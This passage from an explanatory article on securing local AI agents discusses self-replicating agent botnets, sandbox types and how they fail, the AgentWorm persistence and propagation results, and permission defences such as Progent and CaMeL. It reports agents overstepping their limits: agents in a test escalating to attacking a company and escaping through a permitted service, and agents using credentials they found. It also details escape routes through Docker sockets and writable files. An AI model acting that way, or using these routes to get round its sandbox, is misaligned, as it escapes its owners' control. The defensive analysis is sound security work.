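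The criticism is also a weak answer to the botnet warning, which is about what a swarm could do once it is outside the sandbox. A botnet would attack the open internet, where many machines are less secure than OpenAI's sandbox. A criminal who wanted such a swarm also would not have to wait for one to escape.

I expect an objection from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, to hold up better because it concerns the machines the swarm would run on.

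The most capable models need huge data centres, and few places in the world could host them. He would take the fears more seriously if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

Guan and colleagues had already provided some of that evidence in June, but with a much smaller model than the ones Thickstun has in mind. Their adaptive worm supplied its own computing power, whereas OpenAI's highly capable agents depended on OpenAI's computers. However, the worm ran on a weaker model and attacked machines with known weaknesses. For the botnet Amodei describes to appear by September 2027, small models would have to become much more capable, or a swarm would have to gain control of data-centre hardware.

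Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, thinks the second of these is possible. An AI system could run on a cloud service, either paying for it or hiding its use, and its developer could no longer switch it off. But it would first need a copy of the model's weights, which for OpenAI's models are on OpenAI's own servers. If it instead used stolen keys to send requests to those servers, OpenAI could still cut it off.

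Amodei also has a commercial interest in how people see AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them false. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind welcomed his call to slow down, but that doesn't mean they accept his dates for a botnet.

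### What a lasting botnet would still need

Matsuoka warns against reasoning that combines the most impressive part of each case into one very dangerous botnet. Even if researchers have demonstrated every step of an attack separately, the whole attack remains a scenario until someone observes all the steps together.

| What the botnet would need | Closest case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model on captured machines | The adaptive worm ran a small model | A model as capable as those in OpenAI's test |
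| Coordination between many machines | OpenAI's agents divided up their work | The same across machines with different owners |
| Recovery after defenders act | Bandcampro's bots moved to a new server | Repeated recovery without a person |
| Months of steady operation | The worm ran unattended for seven days | Any longer unattended run |

Recovery is probably the hardest of these. Guan and colleagues measured how far their worm spread, but not how long it would last once owners started removing it. To last, a botnet has to capture new machines at least as fast as it loses old ones. It also has to replace the infected machines with GPUs, because copies on cameras and other weak devices depend on them. Defenders who found those machines first could disable many copies at once, at least until the copies reached another GPU.

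OpenAI's agents did show one way a project can outlast the agent that started it. When the agent that created the message board was running out of its computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor that had more. But OpenAI supplied the successor's budget too. A botnet would have to keep finding successors on machines whose owners were trying to remove it.

A botnet that runs itself would also have to stay on task. OpenAI's agents started with a test and ended up attacking a company, so a botnet could keep running but stop doing what its operator wanted. A criminal who needs income from it would have to check on it occasionally.

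For most criminals that would be a small burden. Bandcampro's main contribution to repairing his botnet was shutting down one server on Gemini's instructions. A botnet that needs a few minutes of attention a day would be almost as easy to run as one that needs none, and the model could be much less capable.

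## What does a sandbox stop?

A malicious skill or a worm message does damage through whatever the agent can reach. A sandbox limits that reach, even after an attacker has manipulated the model. But it doesn't protect what is inside it, and a useful agent needs some files, some connections and usually a few accounts inside the sandbox.

### Kinds of isolation

A program must make a system call to open a file or send data. This call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which software handles these calls.

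The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of operating-system rules for an ordinary program. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a tool that applies such rules with Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. The owner lists the folders and websites the program may use, and it can't use any others. This barely slows the program down. However, the program shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw could let it escape.

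A container also uses the host's kernel, but it gives the program its own view of the files, the running programs and the network. Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no network connection or administrative powers, can't change its own system files, and has limits on memory and the number of processes. A container without these restrictions may stop much less.

gVisor puts another program between the container and the kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in gVisor first, and would even then have only limited access to the real kernel. The extra layer costs speed. By Anthropic's figures, pure calculation runs as fast as before, simple system calls take about twice as long, and tasks that open and close many files can take 10 to 200 times as long. The bookkeeper's agent probably spends most of its time waiting for the model and would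 hardly slow down, but installing a large software package could become painful.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Those figures cover only startup, and Anthropic rates the overall performance overhead of virtual machines as high. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, attackers have escaped from containers in practice through kernel flaws, whereas an attacker in a small virtual machine must first get through hardware-enforced barriers. The virtual machine still depends on the software that runs it and emulates its devices, so Anthropic doesn't consider it automatically safer than gVisor.

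The last option, described in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, is to run the tools on a separate computer while the gateway stays on the owner's machine. OpenClaw copies the workspace to that computer once and doesn't copy changes back, so the owner has to fetch any finished work.

| Kind of isolation | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, and any files the rules allow | Very little |
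| Container | Kernel, and any folders the owner connects | Some setup |
| gVisor | Limited access to the kernel | Slow work with many files |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | Memory, speed and setup |
| Separate computer | Perhaps the home network and some accounts | A second machine to pay for and update |

Anthropic calls the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines excellent if they are set up correctly, but this is a judgement about their design, not a measured escape rate.

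A stronger boundary helps only against an attacker who tries to break it. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built exploits software flaws, so a separate kernel might stop it. But AgentWorm and the ClawHavoc skills used permissions that the agent or its owner already had, so they should work as well in a virtual machine as in a container if the agent has access to the same files and connections in both.

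### Controlling outbound connections

An agent confined to one folder can still send that folder's contents to a stranger. It can also fetch new instructions, as agents on Moltbook's four-hour schedule could have done. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that limits on files and connections depend on each other. A compromised agent with an open connection can send out the owner's login keys, and one that can write anywhere may be able to change the system and regain its connection.

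The strictest rule is to block all network access, which is OpenClaw's default for a sandboxed container. The agent can still chat and query the model because the gateway handles both outside the container. But commands inside the container can't download a bank statement or install software.

Owners who need more can route connections through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests. The sandbox has no other network connection. When a command tries to contact a website, the proxy checks the site's name against the owner's list of allowed sites and connects or refuses. It can also log every request. Such a list would have blocked the ClawHavoc skills' downloads unless the owner had allowed the websites that hosted them.

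A list of allowed sites works less well when attackers use the same sites as everyone else. A list that includes GitHub would let PoeLLM's bots read their poem, though it should still block the controller. If the attacker posted the orders on GitHub too, the list wouldn't help. The bookkeeper's agent needs Telegram to do its job, so the list has to allow it, and AgentWorm's direct route needs only the chat.

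A simple proxy also relies on the website name that the program supplies, and it can't inspect encrypted traffic. Some hosting arrangements let a program name an allowed site while it communicates with a different one. To prevent this, the owner can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but the programs in the sandbox must then be set up to trust the proxy's certificate.

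NVIDIA's software for confining agents allows more detailed rules, so an owner can restrict a site to particular programs and types of request. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a ready-made rule that lets only the program git contact GitHub. The software records a fingerprint of each program the first time it runs, and refuses the connection if somebody later replaces the program's file. A script the agent wrote to upload the bookkeeper's records couldn't use git's permission directly, but an attacker might still get the data out by making the agent use git.

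A sandbox should also limit connections to nearby machines, because a sandboxed program that can reach the home network could attack the router or an Ollama server on another computer. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the optional filter for outbound connections blocks local and private addresses by default, along with domain names that resolve to them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the check on names as best-effort, because a name can resolve to a different address by the time the program connects.

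The proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox by adding the key to each request after the agent sends it. A program like NadMesh would then find no key to steal there. An attacker who controlled the agent could still make requests through the proxy and run up a bill, but only until the owner cut the agent off, whereas a stolen key works from anywhere until the owner cancels it.

### Confining the tools or the whole agent

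A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools, though owners often still say that the agent "runs in a sandbox." The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, the agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Blocking a folder in the sandbox settings therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening files there. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with all of the owner's access.

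OpenClaw's sandbox covers more, including the tools that read, write and edit files, but the gateway runs outside it. This keeps the gateway's messaging logins away from commands in the container, but it also leaves plugins unconfined, because they run inside the gateway's process. Anyone who controls the gateway can also change the sandbox settings, as depthfirst demonstrated.

The alternative is to put the entire agent inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a container, a virtual machine or the company's own sandbox tool for any agent that works without asking for approval. It considers the sandbox for shell commands insufficient on its own. With the entire agent inside, a malicious MCP server can reach only what the agent can reach.

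However, the agent's workspace files and its connection to the chat are then inside the sandbox too, so a worm that only needs to alter those files and post messages can still do both. If the bookkeeper's agent kept its workspace files from one session to the next, confining the whole agent would protect the other files on the bookkeeper's computer but not the other agents in the Telegram group.

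### What stopped AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls against their worm. One restricts shell commands, either by allowing only six commands that read files and show the date or by turning the shell off. The other runs all the agent's tools in a Docker container that throws away file changes at the end of a session. They used four of the five models from the main experiment and ran five trials per model, 20 in total, for each combination of infection route and payload.

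| Phase of the attack | No extra control | Shell commands restricted | Tools in a container | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Execution | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Propagation | 76% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| All three phases | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row counts only attacks that succeed in every phase, which makes the two controls look equally good. With shell commands restricted, the payload didn't run, but the worm still spread. The agent has a separate tool for editing files, so it can alter its workspace file without a shell command. The drops from 79% to 75% and from 76% to 70% are small enough to be chance, especially since the first column comes from the earlier experiment.

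Even the zero for execution is less certain than it looks. The paper describes the payload that fetches new orders as needing no shell command and able to work with the shell disabled, yet counts it as a blocked shell command in the defence test. A version that used the agent's own web-fetching tool would probably get past this control. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a payload without shell commands would restore the full attack.

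The zeros for the container have a better basis. If no change made inside the container can reach the real workspace file, more trials would give the same result, however persuasive the worm is. So the result depends on whether a particular owner's container works this way.

OpenClaw's current documentation lists three levels of workspace access. Zhang and colleagues didn't test them separately, but their explanation suggests what each would do.

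| Workspace access | What the tools can do | Could the worm's edit reach the real file? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | Work in a separate folder | No |
| Read-only | Read the real workspace, with the editing tools off | No |
| Read and write | Change the real workspace | Yes |

An owner who turns on the sandbox and then allows writing, perhaps because the agent keeps forgetting things, could therefore lose the protection the paper measured. The default also differs somewhat from the paper's description. OpenClaw now keeps one container per agent unless the owner asks for one per session, so the worm's text might stay in the separate folder for some time. This is harmless only as long as the agent doesn't load its instructions from there.

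This defence also stops the agent from remembering what it learns, because it stores its memories in the same workspace that the worm needs to change. If the bookkeeper says that one client always wants invoices in euros, an agent that can't write to its workspace won't remember this next week. Anthropic suggests a compromise for agents in containers, in which changes go into a separate layer and the owner reviews them before keeping any. That would preserve both the memory and the defence, if the owner reads the changes.

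OpenClaw also has a setting that sandboxes every session except the owner's main one. Group chats never count as the main session, so AgentWorm's chat messages would arrive inside the sandbox, while the bookkeeper's own conversations could still update the agent's memory. But a malicious skill that the bookkeeper set up in the main session would run outside the sandbox, and skills were AgentWorm's most successful route.

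The paper also doesn't measure how useful the confined agents were. An agent that refused every request would score zero too. OpenClaw's default container has no network connection and lacks Node, a program some skills need, so at least some ordinary tasks would fail until the owner loosened the settings. Zhang and colleagues call the sandbox complete mitigation, which is fair for this worm in this test, but the test doesn't show how many owners would keep such a sandbox on.

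A worm may be able to spread without changing any files, as the message in Microsoft's relay game apparently did. OpenClaw's sandbox would do little against such a worm, since messages pass through the gateway, which is outside the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found zero propagation, but they checked in a fresh chat after a restart, so their result is little evidence of what an agent might pass on during the session in which it first reads the message.

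### How sandboxes fail

Owners probably create the most common openings in a sandbox themselves. A container is of little use to the bookkeeper until it has access to the invoice folder, so the bookkeeper connects that folder with write permission. OpenClaw warns that such a connection bypasses the sandbox's file limits. By default, it blocks connections to certain dangerous folders, including system folders and the usual places for cloud and login keys, but this doesn't protect a file of passwords kept in the invoice folder.

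A writable folder can also allow a delayed escape. The agent changes a file inside the sandbox, and a program outside it later runs that file or loads it as settings. The file could be a script that the bookkeeper uses every month, or the agent's own settings, which it loads at its next start. Anthropic's sandbox tool protects some of these files automatically. On Linux, however, it lists the files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't cover files that the session creates afterwards.

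Credentials often end up inside a sandbox unintentionally. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit environment variables, where people often store keys, from the program that started them. By default, the commands can also read most of the computer, including the folders that usually hold cloud and login keys. An attacker would still need a way to send the keys out, which is one reason to limit network connections as well. OpenClaw doesn't pass the host's variables into its container, but the owner may have to add a key by hand for a skill that needs one.

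Access to Docker is more serious, because a program that can give Docker instructions can start a second container with access to the host's entire disk. NadMesh does something similar from outside, through exposed Docker interfaces. Anthropic therefore treats access to Docker's control socket as access to the host. When owners run OpenClaw's gateway in a container, the gateway uses this socket to start the sandboxes. The container therefore offers little protection if an attacker takes over the gateway.

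Some sandboxed agents can run commands outside the sandbox by design. OpenClaw's "elevated" mode runs commands on the host for authorized senders. In Claude Code, the model may retry a command outside the sandbox if the sandbox blocks it. The owner normally has to approve the retry, but it runs without a prompt if an existing rule allows the command. An owner who allowed a download tool, expecting the sandbox to contain it, may not realize that the tool can also run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

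The sandbox's own code can contain mistakes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw, which handled an environment variable unsafely when it built commands for its Docker sandbox. A logged-in user who could set such variables could influence what ran. Version 2026.1.29 fixed both this flaw and the token leak. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's record describes the effect as within the container, so an attacker would have needed something else to reach the host. An assessment from 4 February in the same record lists no known exploitation.

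An agent can also escape a sandbox through a service it is allowed to use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped through OpenAI's own service for installing software. Every connection an owner permits deserves the same suspicion, including connections to other programs on the same machine.

### What current agents ship with

The four products below differ more in their defaults than in their technology. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw and some other agents inside OpenShell, a sandbox NVIDIA designed to enforce rules from outside the agent's process. The last two rows show the defaults when the sandbox is on.

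| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On | Off | On |
| What it confines | Shell commands | Commands the model generates | Tools, but not the gateway | The whole agent |
| Where it allows writing | The working folder, a temporary folder and any the owner adds | The workspace and temporary folders | A separate workspace | Places fixed when the owner creates the sandbox |
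| Connections | The owner approves new sites | None | None | Listed sites, and others the owner approves |

The owner has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox and should then check that it is working. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. On Windows, it never uses the sandbox unless the owner runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment. One setting makes Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox, and another stops the model from retrying blocked commands outside it. OpenClaw is stricter about missing components. If the owner turns on its sandbox but hasn't built the standard container, the tools fail with an instruction to build it. But few published OpenClaw configurations turn the sandbox on.

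Codex requires the least from its owners. It can write to the current folder if the folder is under version control, which lets the owner undo changes. Otherwise, it usually recommends read-only access. It asks for approval before writing elsewhere or using the network. Some folders in the workspace, including those with Codex's own settings, stay read-only, which blocks one route for a delayed escape, but instructions stored elsewhere in the workspace remain writable.

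Owners can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option. OpenAI advises against this except in containers where Codex's own sandbox can't run. The container then has to provide the isolation, and a malicious project could send out anything inside it, including the login for Codex. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes stricter rules for the company's own staff. They can't turn the sandbox off, and unfamiliar websites need approval.

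NemoClaw has the broadest protection at first start, but it lets agents contact some risky sites. In April 2026, its list of permitted sites included GitHub, Telegram, ClawHub and npm, a large public registry of code, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Most owners want their agents to use these sites, but an agent can also receive a worm message or a malicious skill through them. When the agent tries to contact any other site, the owner is asked to approve it. An approval lasts until the owner deletes and recreates the sandbox, so an owner who approves sites in a hurry will gradually build a much longer list.

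NemoClaw also has a "Personal" tier, which lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any public or private address through the two ports that websites use. In this tier, NVIDIA's software doesn't check the site's name or the contents of the traffic. The limits on files and the protection of managed credentials remain, but NVIDIA recommends the tier only for trusted work with trusted data. It therefore doesn't suit an agent that reads clients' emails and messages, though the bookkeeper might choose it because of its name.

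## What should a local agent be allowed to do?

The bookkeeper's agent also uses a mail account and a calendar on other companies' servers, and a sandbox on the bookkeeper's machine doesn't change what those accounts allow.

The usual rule is to grant a local agent only the permissions that its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle of least privilege in 1975, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or mistake.

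A program can still misuse the permissions it needs. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when a user who had no right to change the billing file named it, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. His remedy was to make users supply a permission with the file name, so that the compiler could save their output only where they could write themselves.

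The bookkeeper's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A client can't open the bookkeeper's calendar but can message an agent that can. In *Securing the Swarm*, Gentyala (2026) considers this the main flaw in current agents, because their designers don't separate the agent's authority from the requester's.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent. A programmer knows in advance what kinds of files a compiler will need, but nobody knows what a general-purpose agent will need until it is given a task. Even then, some of its needs may be unclear. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The agent can't know that it will need to post on Slack until it has opened the email. Rules written for one task would block the next, and loosening them enough to allow every possible task would let many attacks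 through.

One solution is to make agents less general. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs limit agents' actions in order to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks."

### Cutting one agent's permissions

Suppose the bookkeeper wants the agent to make appointments. Clients ask for a time in the Telegram group, and the agent checks the calendar and emails a confirmation. The quickest way to set this up is to connect the bookkeeper's own accounts, which typically gives the agent far more access than the job needs.

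| | As usually granted | Enough for appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Read and post in all the bookkeeper's chats | Read and post in one group |
| Calendar | Read, change and delete every entry | See free and busy times, and add entries |
| Mail | Read, send and delete everything in the mailbox | Send to known clients from a separate address |
| Duration | Until the bookkeeper cancels the access | Until the task ends |
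| Approval | Never | For mail to new addresses |

The separate mail account probably helps most. An agent that can't open the bookkeeper's mailbox can't forward old tax correspondence or use the mailbox to reset passwords for other services. If something goes wrong, the bookkeeper can close the agent's account and keep using their own.

The bookkeeper can issue a calendar token that only lets the agent see free times and add entries, and that expires after an hour, so a thief would have little time to use it. But if the agent can renew the token, an attacker who controls the agent can too, so the renewal key should stay outside the agent, for example in a proxy.

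Rules for each task can narrow the permissions further. For example, to arrange a Thursday meeting with one client, the agent needs only Thursday's free times and that client's address.

Owners may also grant permissions without meaning to. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, reports that agents doing routine work in a simulated company sometimes used credentials they came across, although nobody had told them to. A password that an agent can read is in effect a permission, so the simulated company hadn't fully applied least privilege, even though Irregular lists it among the controls that failed. The bookkeeper should limit the agent's accounts and check its folders for stray passwords.

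Together, these limits would stop an injected message in the group from making the agent forward the bookkeeper's mailbox or delete the calendar. But the message could still make the agent send a known client the wrong appointment time, or a false notice that the bookkeeper's bank details have changed. It might also get the agent to repeat the message in the group, which is enough for a simple worm to spread. The agent sends email and posts in the group every day, so these actions differ from its normal work only in their content.

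### Rules for each task

Writing new rules for every appointment would take the bookkeeper longer than making the appointment. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, has a language model write the rules and ordinary software enforce them. It would handle a request for a Thursday meeting like this:

1. Before the agent acts, a model reads the request and the list of available tools. It writes rules that let the agent look up Thursday's free times and email that client.
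2. The software compares every tool call with the rules, including details such as the recipient, and blocks any call that no rule allows. No model takes part in this decision.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a change to the rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow, and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow, the software accepts the change automatically only if

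A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Any other change needs approval. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry might fool the model into proposing that the agent may write to a stranger, but the solver would detect the extra permission.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. They used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules.

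| How Progent handled changes to the rules | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first set of rules never changed | 2.5% |
| Progent approved every change automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first rules and every added permission | 0% |

Automatically approving changes to the rules was safer than allowing no changes, probably because many changes tighten the rules. For example, once the agent has looked up the right recipient, the model can block messages to anyone else. The zero result for human review may be optimistic, because a reviewer in a security experiment presumably expects attacks.

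On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions seemed relevant to the task. On both benchmarks, agents with Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents without it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that it doesn't address attacks on the text an agent writes. If the rules let the agent email a client but don't restrict the wording, Progent would allow the false notice about bank details. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task itself requires.

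A more basic problem is that Progent assumes the request that starts a task is trustworthy. In the group chat, that request comes from a client, whose own agent may carry a worm. In that case, the model would write rules that suit the attacker. The bookkeeper can limit the damage with permanent rules, which Progent checks before the rules for the task. If a permanent rule forbids mail to unknown addresses, the model can't allow it for a single task.

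Owners can add Progent to an existing agent without changing its code by routing the agent's tool calls through a proxy. But calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy. OpenClaw's own file and command tools would probably bypass it, so OpenClaw's developers would have to build Progent into the software.

### A plan that the message can't change

Progent lets the agent read a hostile message and then checks the actions the agent attempts. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, keeps the message away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which Willison proposed splitting the work between two models.

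Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to answer the latest appointment request in the group. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, CaMeL divides such a task between a privileged model, a quarantined model and the software that runs the plan.

1. The privileged model reads the bookkeeper's instruction but not the group's messages. It writes a short program that fetches the request, works out the desired time, checks the calendar and sends a confirmation.
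2. When the program has to interpret the client's message, it calls the quarantined model. This model reads the message but has no tools, and it returns only a value, such as a date.
3. The software attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the owner's policies. It can refuse the call or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

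A message that tells the agent to forward the mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the privileged model never sees the message. But the message can still change the values the program uses. If the program takes the client's address from the chat, an attacker can supply a different one, and the agent will send the confirmation there. To prevent this, the bookkeeper would need a policy against sending mail to any address that came from a chat message.

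CaMeL's main disadvantage is that the privileged model has to plan the whole task in advance. If the client writes that a tax adviser must attend too, the agent can't check the adviser's calendar unless the plan already allows for that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents that each ran CaMeL, using 112 tasks from industrial maintenance. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models may be better at anticipating what a task will need.

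Separating planning from reading can reduce an agent's usefulness much less when the plan doesn't depend on the content. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a similar split between a planner and a reader on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had to summarise web pages. None of the 210 attacks succeeded, and nine out of ten summaries of harmless pages were still adequate. The paper calls this a friendly case. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a newer way to authorise tool calls, found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple defences based on prompts or filters, because CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

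Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL into CaMeLoT, which can reject a bad plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. If mail to a new address requires approval and the program never asks for it, the agent may do all the other work before failing at the last step. CaMeLoT first maps every path the program could take. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. It can also check that something eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. Because it assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times, it may reject some safe plans.

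### Handing part of the task to another agent

Suppose the bookkeeper adds a second agent that only sends mail. To confirm an appointment, it needs the client's address, the text and permission to send one message. It doesn't need access to the calendar or the group, and its permission should end once it has sent the message. If the client's agent will choose the time, the bookkeeper's agent should send it a list of free times rather than a token for the calendar.

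But an agent with narrow permissions can still use them for the wrong person. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. They hid a hostile instruction in the database and asked the coordinator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants.

The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The notification agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. It was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

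The paper proves that this applies to any hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, if its agents can freely use the result of one tool in their requests to another. Some ordinary user request will then let the untrusted data affect an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' solution, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of values. It rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. The bookkeeper's mail agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied address. Its privileged model couldn't read the text or the address, so neither could change the model's plan.

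The researchers tested the defences on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, making 949 attempts for each model and defence.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

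Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and every attack that succeeded used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any defence, which suggests that they were too weak to test the strongest models properly. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on values, so these figures mainly show whether an attacker can change an agent's plan. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL in each agent.

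The guarantee depends on the software tracking every value correctly. The current version can lose track of untrusted data that affects a value only indirectly, for example by determining whether the program changes that value.

Multi-CaMeL also works only in a hierarchy with one agent at the top, and the paper leaves networks of equals for future research. In the Telegram group, no agent is in charge, and any labels disappear when an agent posts plain text. The bookkeeper can still follow the paper's principle that text shouldn't become more trusted by passing between agents. This means labelling everything from the group as untrusted on arrival, including messages from familiar agents.

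Progent can apply one shared set of rules to a whole group of agents or separate rules to each agent. Shi and colleagues recommend separate rules when the agents have different users or very different permissions. But they tested only shared rules, on a coordinator and six specialised agents that all worked for the same user.

### Removing permissions after an untrusted read

Zha and Wang, whose worm spread between agent frameworks, argue that fixed permissions are the wrong tool against worms. They tried their attack on one framework with different permissions turned off.

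| Permissions | Did the worm persist? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No writing to files | No | Yes |
| Minimal permissions | No | No |

Only the last setting stopped the worm completely, and it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. Fixed permissions can't distinguish a note that the bookkeeper asked for from a note that a worm asked for, because both are permitted writes. Zha and Wang therefore look at the order of events. They write the dangerous sequence as

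W ≺ R ≺ A,

where ≺ means "happens before". W is a tainted write, in which the agent saves text that an attacker has influenced. R is an exposed read, in which that text enters the model's context again. A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message to another agent, running a command or changing a file that loads automatically. In the example, the agent might copy a hostile message into its task list on Monday, load the list on Tuesday and then send the message to every client.

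Their defence breaks the sequence at different points for different kinds of text:

- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only the owner can, through a separate update.
- The agent can write to ordinary files, but the software labels any file that may contain an attacker's text. It won't load such a file into the model's context while the agent can still take high-risk actions. Conventional programs can still process the file, for instance to check its format.
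- The model can suggest entries for the agent's long-term memory, but the software accepts only those that fit a fixed form and come from an allowed source. It also limits how much authority an entry can have and how long it can last. The agent could remember that a client pays in euros if the form has a field for currency. It couldn't save a free-form instruction for later.
- The agent can read outside text such as websites, emails and messages from other agents. After it does, the software treats the model's context as contaminated and either blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

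The last rule would also apply to worms that never read or write a file, such as the relay message in Microsoft's test. An infected agent would need approval to pass the message on.

The same rule also restricts almost everything the bookkeeper's agent does. It reads the group before making any appointment, and afterwards it can't send a confirmation or even reply in the group without approval. Contamination lasts until the software resets the context or a check outside the model clears it. For an appointment, a small program could extract only the date, confirm that it is valid and pass it to a fresh context. CaMeL does something similar with its quarantined model. This approach works only for requests that fit a form. Zha and Wang report that their defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. But they tested it on only one framework, and they don't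 say how many ordinary tasks they tried or how much the defence slowed the agent down.

They also prove that, under four assumptions, their defence prevents any attacker's text from completing the sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. Those assumptions could easily fail on a local agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The software checks every exposed read and every high-risk action | A script sends a message without going through the agent's own tools |
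| Labels stay attached to files from one session to the next | A shell command copies the text into a new file without its label |
| The software starts with files it knows are clean | A worm altered the files before the owner installed the defence |
| Only something outside the model can clear a label | The owner lets the model decide which text is safe |

Another gap is that the proof treats every high-risk action after an untrusted read as blocked, although the defence lets a person approve one. If the bookkeeper approves a worm's message, the worm spreads. The theorem also covers only the spread of worms, so a contaminated agent could still give the bookkeeper a false summary of what a client wrote.

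The bookkeeper can adopt the defence without persuading anyone else in the federated network to do the same, because it treats messages from other agents as untrusted whatever software those agents run. The bookkeeper's node would then stop passing the worm on, although the client's agent could still infect others.

### When approvals tire the owner

All these designs can send a person a request to approve an action, but people who get too many requests stop reading them. Attackers could trigger requests until the owner gives in. An agent that has read a malicious skill may also keep sending requests on its own, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Trend Micro's test.

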